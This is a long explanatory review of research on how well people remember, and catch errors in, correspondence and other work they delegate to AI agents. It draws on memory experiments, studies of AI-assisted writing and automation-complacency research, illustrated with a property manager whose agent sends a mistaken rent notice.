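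In a third experiment, also with 160 people, the researchers told half of them before the final list that they would not get it back, then gave it back anyway. Of this half, 44% reproduced the added word, compared with 66% of those who had expected the list all along. When the researchers asked people to pick out the added word, 75% of the first group succeeded, compared with 54% of the second. This is the most direct evidence that counting on a record makes changes to it harder to spot. People who expected to lose the list presumably studied it harder, so they could compare the file with what they remembered. However, Pereira and colleagues point out that getting the list back unexpectedly may also have made people suspicious.

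After each warning, more than 40% of people still accepted the added word. People also learned of the tampering immediately before the list on which the researchers tested the effect of that news, so the experiments can't show whether a manager who catches her agent in a mistake in March will still be checking its log in May.

Some people catch more changes because they are more cautious in general. In the 160-person experiment on tampering, those who left out the added word on the fourth list had already reproduced fewer of the genuine words on the first three lists, 80% against 93% for everyone else. An equally cautious manager would stop more bad notices but also delay more good ones.

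### From a word file to an agent's log

The students had a large advantage over a manager who reads her agent's log, because they had heard and typed every genuine word themselves no more than a minute or so before they looked at the file again. Those who hesitated over an unfamiliar word were right to do so. If an agent has handled the whole exchange, every entry in the log is new to the manager, so she can't use unfamiliarity to spot a false one. Risko and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool in daily life than in their laboratory, because days or months may pass before they consult a record. A manager who never saw the message is even worse off, because she has no memory of it to compare with the log.

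On the other hand, the word lists meant nothing to the people who typed them, so an added word was wrong only because it had not been on the original list. The manager would notice at once if a log entry gave flat 12 six months rent-free, whether or not she remembered the exchange, because she would never agree to it. But this protects her only against errors that clash with what she knows. Risko and colleagues expect that people would readily accept an added word that suited the theme of a list. In the same way, the manager might accept an entry that gives flat 12 seven days instead of ten, because it fits her general sense that she has been lenient with late payers.

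In these experiments, researchers also deliberately altered a record that had been correct, without the person's knowledge. Nobody normally rewrites a manager's sent mail, and she is right to trust it. An agent's log is more likely to be wrong from the start, because the agent left something out or misdescribed it when it made the entry. She then has no earlier, correct version of the entry to remember. She would have to compare the log with the message the agent sent, which she can do only if she still has the message and opens it.

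All of these experiments added a word, so they did not test whether people notice omissions, such as the extension missing from Friday's notice. People may be worse at noticing omissions than additions, because an added word is on the screen and can make a reader hesitate.

The researchers also put the file in front of the participants and invited them to use it, so the participants did not have to decide whether to look. With an accurate file, they scored close to 100%. The manager's sent mail would help her just as much, but nothing in Friday's notice prompts her to search it. Knowing that she has forgotten most of the week's details helps her only a little, because she would also have to suspect that one of them concerned this tenant.

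## What do people remember of text that AI helped them write?

Since 2025, several research groups have tested what people remember of text they produced with a chatbot. This task is closer to working with an agent's drafts than studying word lists is. The experiments measure three kinds of memory. The property manager may recognise Tuesday's reply to flat 12 as something she worked on when she sees it again. Without seeing it, she may recall that the tenant has ten more days to pay. She may also remember whether she or the agent chose the ten days, which is called source memory.

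Recall matters most on Friday, because the notice doesn't show her the reply sent on Tuesday. Source memory, which here means remembering whether she or the agent wrote a message, matters more for supervising the agent over time. If she thinks she granted an extension when the agent did, she won't learn that the agent readily grants extensions.

### Recognising one's own work a week later

One of these experiments, reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), tested recognition and source memory together. The 184 participants, adults in Britain and the United States, each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They entered five ideas of one to three words for each problem, then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas.

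Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone produced work with its help on both, on only the ideas, on only the sentences, and on neither. When they used the chatbot, they could paste its text and delete parts but could not type anything of their own into the answer, which is closer to approving a draft than to rewriting one.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. They said whether they remembered working on each one and, if so, whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work, so most had probably not tried to memorise it.

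| Who supplied the idea and the sentence | Recognised working on it | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person supplied both | About 98% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot idea, person's sentence | 97.3% | 37.7% (odds down 95%) | 79.0% (odds down 65%) |
| Person's idea, chatbot sentence | 94.7% | 64.0% (odds down 86%) | 80.0% (odds down 63%) |
| Chatbot supplied both | 87.9% | 79.3% (odds down 68%) | 89.2% (odds down 23%) |

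These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The recognition estimates are higher than the raw results, in which people recognised 87% of their sentences overall. By either measure, most people still recognised what they had worked on after a week, even when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording.

However, people said they remembered working on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had seen before. The researchers had put a distinctive name in each of these sentences, such as "AquaClean" for a type of kelp, which should have made them easier to reject. A manager who has dealt with several requests for late payment might likewise feel she remembers an extension she has never seen. If a log entry looks familiar to her, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is right.

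### Forgetting whose idea it was

The 95% fall in the table is a fall in odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. When people had supplied both the idea and the sentence, they were right about the idea's source 92.4% of the time, or about 12 right answers for each wrong one. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right 37.7% of the time, or about 0.6 right answers for each wrong one. Going from 12 to 0.6 is a fall of 95%, but accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points.

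An accuracy of 38% is still worse than a coin toss. People claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own mostly when they had written the sentences themselves. A manager who rewrites an agent's draft in her own words might similarly come to believe that she chose the ten days herself.

People may have done badly on the two mixed combinations partly because they guessed from the wording. During the test they saw their sentences again but not the original ideas, and 58% said that features such as tone, grammar or length had helped them decide. Someone who used the style to judge who had written a sentence, and then gave the same answer for the idea, would do well when both had the same source and badly when they did not. The table shows this pattern, and people's answers to the two questions tended to go together.

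Zindulka and colleagues argue that people relied mainly on memory to identify each sentence's source, because people in other studies could tell AI text from human text only 50% to 55% of the time. But recognising one's own style may be easier than recognising a stranger's. The researchers used a second model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the idea's source 39% of the time and the sentence's source 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with the idea and the chatbot with the sentence.

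According to *Bridging the AI-Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and Buschek, 2026), people work out where a memory came from using clues such as how the text looked, where they were and how hard they had to think. AI writing tools provide few such clues, because their text usually appears in the same font as the user's own and takes little effort to produce. An agent's draft in a manager's usual email window also provides few clues. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the clues to test which ones mattered.

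At the end of the test, people also overestimated their own accuracy, on average by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative to the true score, so someone who got half of the ideas right would typically estimate 56%.

That error was modest, but people's confidence in individual answers was more misleading. When they had written a sentence about a chatbot's idea, they were usually wrong about where the idea came from, yet they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In the word-list experiments, by contrast, people who lost a list they had expected to keep knew roughly how much they had forgotten. A manager may therefore realise that she has forgotten the details of a letter and look them up, but not notice when she misremembers who wrote it.

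### Recalling what the text said

The best-known evidence on recall comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided 54 people, mostly students, from five universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another could use a search engine without AI answers, and the third used no tools. Everyone had 20 minutes to answer a question such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. In an interview right afterwards, the researchers asked them to quote any sentence from their essay from memory.

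In the first session, when nobody expected to be asked for a quotation, none of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly, compared with 15 of the search-engine users and 16 of those who had no tools. When people knew the question was coming, 14 of the ChatGPT users answered correctly in the second session and 12 in the third. In each of the other groups, 16 people did so in both sessions.

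Using ChatGPT therefore didn't prevent people from learning their text. Most could remember a sentence when they had a reason to, which suggests that they hadn't paid much attention to the wording in the first session. A manager is usually in the same position as people in that session, because nobody warns her that she will need to remember a reply later.

The study also recorded brain activity and found weaker connectivity in ChatGPT users, which attracted much of the public attention. But Kosmyna says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can indicate either deeper engagement or being overwhelmed. The quotation results are more relevant to correspondence than the brain recordings.

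Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the study's size, statistics and reporting. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The small sample is a serious problem for many of the comparisons, but less so for the first quotation test, where the difference between none and 16 out of 18 is far too large to be chance.

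Their objection to using quotation as a measure of memory is more damaging. Kosmyna and colleagues do not explain in detail how they matched quotations to the essays, and sentences written by ChatGPT may be more complicated and so harder to repeat. People can also forget the wording of an argument and still understand it. The manager needs to remember that flat 12 has ten more days, but does not need to remember the wording of the letter. The interviewers asked everyone to summarise their main points, which would have tested this kind of understanding, but the study does not include the results.

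In an optional fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and people who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part, and Stanković and colleagues point out that the study reports opposite quotation results in two places. In a simpler test, the researchers showed each person the three essay questions they had answered before. All nine people who had written without tools recognised all three, but only three of the nine who had used ChatGPT did. This is weak evidence that some people had forgotten even the subject of an essay they had produced with AI.

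A smaller experiment comes closest to repeating the quotation test and also tests memory for content. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write eight short texts on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. Each person wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots designed to make them do more work. After an interview and 50 sums, they saw the eight topics and wrote down as much as they could remember of each text, including its arguments and examples. Two researchers scored every passage from 0 (no recall) to 1 (full recall).

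People's recall scores averaged 0.88 for text they had written alone and 0.38 for text they had written with the ordinary chatbot. After using the ordinary chatbot, they correctly picked their own sentence from four options, one of which was a paraphrase, 63% of the time. They did better in every other condition, but most of those differences could be due to chance. Using a chatbot thus seems to harm recall, which the manager needs on Friday, more than recognition.

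This gap in recall is much larger than the advantage of about ten points that people usually get from producing words instead of reading them. One likely reason is that the word-list experiments made people read every word, while a chatbot user can paste a paragraph after glancing at it. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss, because everyone wrote both with and without help, and the gap was twice its usual size in word-list experiments with that kind of design. All of this happened within about an hour, so the results show how much people took in rather than how fast they forgot it.

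### Deciding what to say and finding the words

The results for the six demanding chatbots help show whether people remember a reply because they decided what it should say or because they composed it, which the word lists did not settle. One chatbot made users write a tentative answer before it gave feedback and added ideas. Many users stated a clear position and then let the chatbot turn it into prose. Their recall was not reliably better than with the ordinary chatbot. Another chatbot only asked questions, so users had to write the text themselves, and their average score was 0.40 higher than with the ordinary chatbot.

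Extra time doesn't explain these results. People remembered text best when they had written it alone, even though writing with each of the six demanding chatbots took longer on average.

The recognition results from the 184-person experiment weakly support the same conclusion. People were slightly better at recognising an idea when the chatbot had come up with it and they had worded it than when they had come up with it and the chatbot had worded it. Putting an idea into words seems to help memory in a way that coming up with it does not. If so, a manager who tells her agent to give the tenant of flat 12 ten more days, and never reads the letter, may remember the extension less well than if she had written the letter herself.

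But people who give an opinion on nuclear power for an experiment don't have to live with the consequences. A manager who weighs a tenant's record against next week's mortgage payment makes a more memorable decision. These experiments don't show how much of that decision she would remember if she left the writing to an agent.

The longer-term evidence is more about learning and planning than about writing. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test after 45 days than students who used traditional study methods. The students were trying to learn a subject, which people answering mail usually are not.

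Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, studied 297 people who wrote work briefs with AI. Some used a version of the tool that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft. There was some evidence that this group remembered the topics better three days later. They also wrote better briefs, but rated the tool as less helpful. Everyone in the experiment used AI, so the results show that how people use AI can affect what they remember, but not how much they would have remembered without it.

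### Writing up an event with a chatbot

If a manager uses an agent to help her write up a telephone call with a tenant, the agent's wording could change what she remembers of the call. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation. They showed 28 people a silent 36-second surveillance video of a shop robbery. Fifteen minutes later, each person wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used ordinary GPT-4, while 15 used a version that followed a standard police protocol and asked open questions about what they had seen. After another hour, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

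Both groups got about 24 of the 50 questions right, so the protocol made no clear difference to how many facts people remembered. This result doesn't show whether using GPT-4 harmed their memory, because nobody wrote a statement without it and nobody took the test before using it.

In the group with the protocol, people who felt they had a clear picture of the robbery tended to know more facts. The other group showed no such link, but people in it who felt they had a clear picture tended to trust GPT-4's output more. The groups were so small that this difference may not appear in a larger study.

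The interviews are more relevant to mail. Some people noticed when GPT-4 added a sound, because the video was silent. They were less sure about plausible additions, such as the colour of someone's clothes or the number of people present, and tended to blame their own memory instead of the AI. One person said of such details, "I just didn't know how to correct it". An agent's account of a telephone call could mislead a manager in the same way.

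Zhou and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2024) that did include a comparison without AI. Witnesses who answered questions from a chatbot based on a large language model reported more false memories than those in the comparison groups, and some of the errors persisted. The experiment simulated a police interview, in which a questioner can suggest details. An agent that drafts a note can also suggest details, but one that only corrects spelling has much less opportunity to do so.

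### The missing experiment on messages

No published experiment appears to have tested what people remember of messages that an AI agent drafted or sent for them. Research on AI-assisted email has examined other questions, such as whether people feel they wrote replies that were built from their answers to AI-generated questions. Any estimate of how much a manager would remember of her agent's correspondence is therefore an inference from studies of people writing essays, short opinion pieces and ideas about plastic waste.

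Everyone in those experiments took some part in producing the text, if only by asking for it and pasting it, much like a manager who edits or approves a draft. If the agent sends replies automatically, the manager may never see them, so what she knows depends less on how well she remembers them than on whether she reads the log. Zindulka and colleagues expect memory to be worse when AI makes decisions by itself, but they did not test this.

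The essays and ideas also didn't commit the participants to anything, and they lost nothing by forgetting them. People may read a draft more carefully when it costs them money or could start a dispute, so they may forget less about important commitments than the experiments suggest. But a ten-day extension is a small matter, and people delegate small matters to avoid thinking about them. The recall tests also scored quotations or whole passages, while a commitment may be a single number. A manager could forget nearly all of a letter and still know the new date, or remember its friendly tone but forget the date.

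None of the writing experiments followed people through months of delegation, during which a manager would get to know her agent's habits. If it had always given late payers ten days, she could work out what it had probably told flat 12 without remembering the letter. She would be wrong about any tenant it had given a fortnight instead.

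## What happens to people who watch automation instead of doing the task?

A manager who lets an agent answer her routine mail becomes its supervisor. Operators of chemical plants, power stations and airliners have supervised automation for decades, and psychologists have measured how well they notice when it goes wrong. People who watch often do worse than people who do the task themselves. Researchers still disagree about why, and about whether this also happens to experienced people in real jobs.

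### The knowledge that doing the work supplied

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants. She argued that designers who think human operators are unreliable replace them wherever they can and leave them whatever is too hard to automate. The operators usually have to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't. Both jobs require skill and knowledge that people get from doing the work that has been automated.

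An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and have to correct, and may not be able to tell whether the process is faulty or their own skill has faded. This tends to happen at a bad time, because people usually have to take over when something unusual is happening.

Knowledge of how a plant behaves also fades without use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Something similar could happen in a property firm. A manager who has spent ten years dealing with late payers can draw on that experience when she reads an agent's replies, but a colleague who joins after the agent has taken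 over the mail will have much less to draw on.

Bainbridge uses the term "working storage" for what operators know about the plant at a given moment, which is the part of her argument closest to situation awareness. It consists mostly of conclusions, such as what they expect to happen and what they have decided to do about it, rather than raw readings. Building it takes time, so operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation must act with much less knowledge of the plant's current state. For a manager who answers her own mail, working storage might include the conclusion that there is no point in chasing flat 12 for rent until the week after next.

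Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she points out that people can copy numbers down without taking them in. Repeatedly tapping "approve" on an AI agent's messages takes even less thought than copying numbers.

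An operator may also be unable to check a computer that works faster than a person and uses more factors in its decisions. According to Bainbridge, the operator can only judge whether those decisions seem acceptable. An operator who judged the notice to flat 12 this way would find it acceptable.

Bainbridge argued from other people's research and her own knowledge of industrial plants, and she did not measure how much awareness operators lose. Some of her points apply only weakly to mail. For example, a manager who still writes the difficult letters won't forget how to write one. But if she answers no routine mail, her working storage will contain only what she remembers from summaries.

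### Slower decisions after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested directly for this loss of awareness. In their experiment, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends a choice by applying stored rules. The system had five levels of control. At the first level, people decided alone. At the second, the system recommended a choice. At the third, it acted if they consented, and at the fourth, it acted unless they vetoed its choice. At the fifth, it acted by itself. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. The researchers timed these decisions and asked people about the situation to measure their awareness.

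After the automation failed, people who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had relied on it could still report the basic facts in front of them. Their loss of awareness was mainly a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for their task.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for such losses. People might pay less attention because they trust the automation or grow tired of watching it. Automation can also change the feedback they get. Or they might look at the same information but process it passively because they no longer have to use it. The researchers thought passive processing was the most likely cause. The participants' answers support this, because people who had stopped looking, or whose screens showed less, should have missed basic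 facts as well as their meaning. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of passive processing, so this remains an inference.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, by Kaber and Endsley, describes a passive processor as someone who observes what another controller does and then agrees or disagrees. This person scans information but does not plan, choose or carry out a response. A manager who approves an agent's replies does almost the same thing. She may know that the tenant in flat 12 wrote and that the agent gave him ten days, but not have considered what the rent ledger will show on Friday.

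The harm in the navigation experiment was a delay, which can be dangerous for a pilot but matters little to a property manager who needs an extra minute to understand a thread. Everyone in the experiment also knew that the expert system had stopped helping. Endsley's out-of-the-loop problem includes difficulty both in detecting a failure and in understanding the state of the system. The experiment mostly tested understanding, while the manager's difficulty on Friday is that she doesn't know that something has failed.

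### Checking less after a steady run

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people detect automation failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. It missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

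After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a constant level were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in performance. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency. Some people in the constant group had consistently poor automation, so steady performance, as well as a good record, may make people stop checking. An agent that sends its principal's tenants sensible rent reminders every week for three months would have both.

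People detected failures very efficiently when watching for malfunctions was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. They missed failures only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A manager who clears her approvals between viewings and phone calls divides her attention in much the same way. If she set aside ten minutes a day for approvals alone, she would probably catch more of the errors visible on the page. This would help less with an error that depends on context, like the notice to flat 12.

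Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Nobody can watch everything, so a sensible person looks less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. A manager who closely reads one notice in ten will miss most of the bad ones, but that may still be the right choice if bad notices are rare and easy to withdraw. To show that she is complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often she ought to check and then find that she checks less often.

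The flight simulation did not set such a standard. It compared two groups, and one of them may have been checking more than it needed to. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which operators performed worse overall with computer assistance, because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. A manager who thinks through each reply before reading the agent's version would be in the same position. The objection is a good one, but it assumes that people know roughly how often the automation fails. A manager who never finds out about the errors she missed will think her agent is more reliable than it is, so the rate of checking that seems sensible to her may be too low.

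### Believing the machine over other evidence

Complacency concerns how much people check, whereas automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). In one flight simulation, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle in response to such an alert.

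A complacent manager approves the notice to flat 12 without reading it, while a manager with automation bias reads it, vaguely remembers the tenant saying something about paying late, and assumes the agent took this into account. The witnesses who blamed their own memory when GPT-4 added a detail to their statement reasoned similarly. Spending longer on each notice would help the complacent manager more than the biased one, who already has a reason for doubt and sets it aside.

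The two problems overlap, and either could lead to an unnoticed failure. Some researchers regard them as different forms of the same misuse of automation. Someone who trusts a system too much may check it less often and give too little weight to what they see when they do. There is some evidence that people show less automation bias when they are accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. This is mildly encouraging, because a principal is accountable for what her agent sends, although she may not feel accountable while tapping through a list.

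### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who watch a reliable system get less practice at catching errors. Bainbridge says operators will not monitor automation effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. People can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour, so automation becomes harder to watch as it improves.

When errors are rare, people also have less reason to act on their doubts. Suppose the manager feels uneasy about 80% of the bad notices she reads and 5% of the good ones. If one notice in ten is bad, she will doubt 80 bad notices and 45 good ones in every 1,000. Nearly two in three of her doubts are correct, so it is worth searching the sent mail each time. If only one notice in 200 is bad, she will doubt about four bad notices and 50 good ones, and about 13 searches in 14 will find nothing. She will learn to ignore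 her doubts, even though she still judges each notice as well as before.

These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who checks for something uncommon. A high rate of missed errors also doesn't necessarily mean that delegation has gone badly. If she investigates every doubt with the first agent, she stops 80 of the 100 bad notices and sends 20. With the second, she could approve everything unread and send only five. An agent that makes fewer errors can leave her tenants better off even if she stops catching any, provided the remaining errors are no worse than the earlier ones. They may well be worse if the agent goes wrong only in complicated disputes.

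### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The flight simulation compared different patterns of reliability, but a principal also has to choose how much to hand over. Higher degrees of automation may help more while everything works and do more harm when something fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

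Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as a higher degree if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. With messages, triage mostly belongs to the first two stages. An agent that drafts a reply has usually also proposed a decision, and one that sends replies automatically covers all four stages.

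Each experiment was given a score for how closely the ranking of its conditions by performance matched their ranking by degree of automation. A score of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every step. While the automation worked, the average score was +0.51 across 16 experiments. After it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. The scores reflect only the order of the results, not the size of the differences, so they can't be converted into a number of extra mistakes.

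The average for situation awareness was −0.29 across 11 experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five of them and rose in two, while four found no effect. This average is harder to interpret than the others. In some of the experiments, people answered questions about what they knew, but the researchers also counted certain mistakes, including following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. The average therefore can't show that people made those mistakes because they knew less. Concluding that would be the circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness complain about.

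The trade-off was sharpest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In experiments with this kind of automation, the average score was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure comes from only two experiments, both by the same three researchers, because the other four did not measure how people coped with a breakdown.

Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves. They attribute this to the generation effect, in which people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them. If they are right, a principal loses more understanding by letting an agent draft replies than by letting it sort the mail, and Siegler, who still writes all his own replies, has kept the task that helps him more. However, the researchers offered this as an interpretation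 of their results and did not test it, and remembering a few more words from a list is very different from regaining control of a failing system.

Until then, many researchers had hoped that a medium degree of automation would save people work while keeping them sufficiently involved, an assumption described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Onnasch and her colleagues found no medium degree without this drawback. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a breakdown matters a great deal.

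The failures in the nine recovery experiments also differed from the one in the manager's office, because the automation stopped and people had to take over. If her agent stopped, she would notice the unanswered mail and could read back through the threads. Instead, she has an agent that makes a mistake and keeps working. Studies of people checking the work of AI agents are closer to her situation.

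### When automation improves awareness

Endsley herself co-wrote one of the studies that found higher awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Kaber and Endsley (1997) described the same experiment in more detail. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and earned rewards for eliminating them before they arrived. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they had to decide which to deal with first. In some trials, the automation failed three times and left them in manual control for a minute. In others, the researchers froze the screen without warning and asked questions about all three levels of situation awareness.

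Students understood the situation better when the computer chose the strategy or helped choose it. They knew more about which boxes mattered most and how far they had got with them. The researchers think people who no longer had to choose had more time to take in the rest of the screen. Similarly, a manager with an overfull inbox might understand the week's business better if she didn't have to answer every small request herself.

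When the students had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process, they took longer to regain control after a failure and dealt with fewer boxes afterwards. Kaber and Endsley suggest that they overlooked what was happening at that moment because they were thinking about future boxes. When the computer both chose the strategy and carried it out, students understood the situation better but recovered less well from failures. Better understanding therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will cope well when the automation fails.

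The results also depend on what people do with the attention they save. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, drivers who use automation and turn to other activities are less aware of the situation than people who drive manually. Adaptive cruise control only maintains the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, so the driver still has to watch the road, but a driver whose car also steers can do something else. Likewise, a manager who delegates her messages to an agent and spends the saved hour at the gym will know only what is in the agent's summary.

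### The dispute over real work

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off in an experiment where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, with either no automation or one of three degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected reduction in workload or harm to performance when something failed.

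They concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so laboratory results may not predict what happens in a power plant.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. In the failures that Jamieson and Skraaning analysed, a valve in the plant did not close. The computer system that guided the crews kept working, so there was little reason to expect it to make them worse at dealing with the broken valve. A proper test would have made the system recommend a wrong step or leave out something important.

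Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. It tested whether crews knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings of being out of the loop got worse with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. They added that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference after a failure.

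In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues regard the matter as open, which seems fair. The plant experiment is a good reason not to assume that professionals lose awareness whenever they get more help. But it provides little evidence about what happens when the assistant itself fails, which is the failure that matters for correspondence. An agent may well help a manager deal with a tenant who doesn't pay, a problem like the stuck valve, but a notice that ignores an extension is a fault in the assistant.

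The objection about awareness also applies to mail. An experienced manager knows that payment dates matter whether or not she answers letters, so only a question about a particular date could show that delegating them has made her less aware.

### How an inbox differs from a cockpit

Much of the danger in a cockpit or control room comes from having too little time. Operators can't rebuild their mental picture of the system in the seconds before an accident, and the students in Endsley and Kaber's experiment had only a minute of manual control each time. A rent notice can usually wait until the afternoon, so the manager can spend ten minutes reading the thread and then know almost as much as if she had handled it herself. Bainbridge's operators came in early to get a feel for the plant in much the same way. Some mail is more urgent, such as a last-minute request from a buyer's solicitor on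 the day of a sale. More often, people are rushed because of how they use the tools, as when someone expects to clear forty approvals before lunch and has only a few seconds for each.

Mail also leaves a permanent record. A pilot who wasn't looking when a needle moved may never know what it showed, but a reply the agent sent on Tuesday will still be in the sent-mail folder on Friday. This is the main reason to expect being out of the loop to do less harm in correspondence than in aviation. However, the record helps only if the person who delegated the mail thinks to check it, whereas a control room operator has the instruments in view all day.

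The manager gets much slower and less certain feedback than a pilot does. An aircraft responds to its controls within moments, so a pilot can often tell from how it flies that something is wrong. The manager may hear nothing for days after a bad notice goes out. The tenant might complain, or he might pay at once to avoid trouble and decide not to renew his lease. If he complains by email, the agent may answer him without her knowing. Without feedback, she can't learn how often her agent makes mistakes, so she can't work out how much checking would be enough.

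Designers of cockpits and control rooms also work hard to make faults visible. Bainbridge argued that plants need alarms because people can't be expected to notice rare events unaided. Automation can still hide a fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot kept correcting for the imbalance, and the crew did not see how serious the problem had become. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled and dived steeply.

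Most of an agent's context-dependent errors set off no alarm, because the software would need the missing fact to recognise the error, and an agent that had used that fact would probably not have made the mistake. An agent can also compensate for a growing problem, much as the autopilot did. Suppose a tenant writes every few days about a broken boiler, and each time the agent apologises and promises to chase the plumber. Each reply is polite and reasonable, and the daily summary lists each message as answered. A manager writing the replies herself would probably lose patience with the plumber by the third.

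## How often do people catch errors in drafts and agents' work?

In recent experiments, people who checked AI-written drafts or an agent's finished work missed about half to two thirds of the errors. Many of them knew enough to catch the errors, or could have found what they needed in a few minutes. The property manager's task on Friday is harder in one respect, because the fact that makes the notice wrong is in another thread and nothing in the notice points to it.

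### Errors on the page and errors of context

A careful reader can spot some errors from the text alone, such as when a rent notice asks for £900 in its first paragraph and £9,000 in its last, but reading the text won't reveal a context-dependent error like the one in the notice to flat 12.

Whether an error is visible depends on what the reader knows. A doctor sees at once that a dose is ten times too high, while most patients would have to look it up. Doctors keep that knowledge for years, and they won't lose it by letting an agent answer a week's mail. The manager, however, could have learned about the extension only from the exchange itself or from a record of it. Experiments in which experts check drafts are therefore better evidence of how carefully people read than of what they stop knowing when they delegate.

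Some data from Stanford suggest that people discard drafts with obvious errors but miss subtle ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to label errors in 1,570 replies that a language model had drafted for clinicians. The clinicians used 132 drafts and discarded the rest. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. The used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered (by 8 percentage points), to include another patient's data (2.4 points) or to have the wrong name in the greeting (2.3 points). But they were slightly more likely to fail to address a patient's need for more urgent care (1.1 points) or to depart from clinical guidelines (0.9 points).

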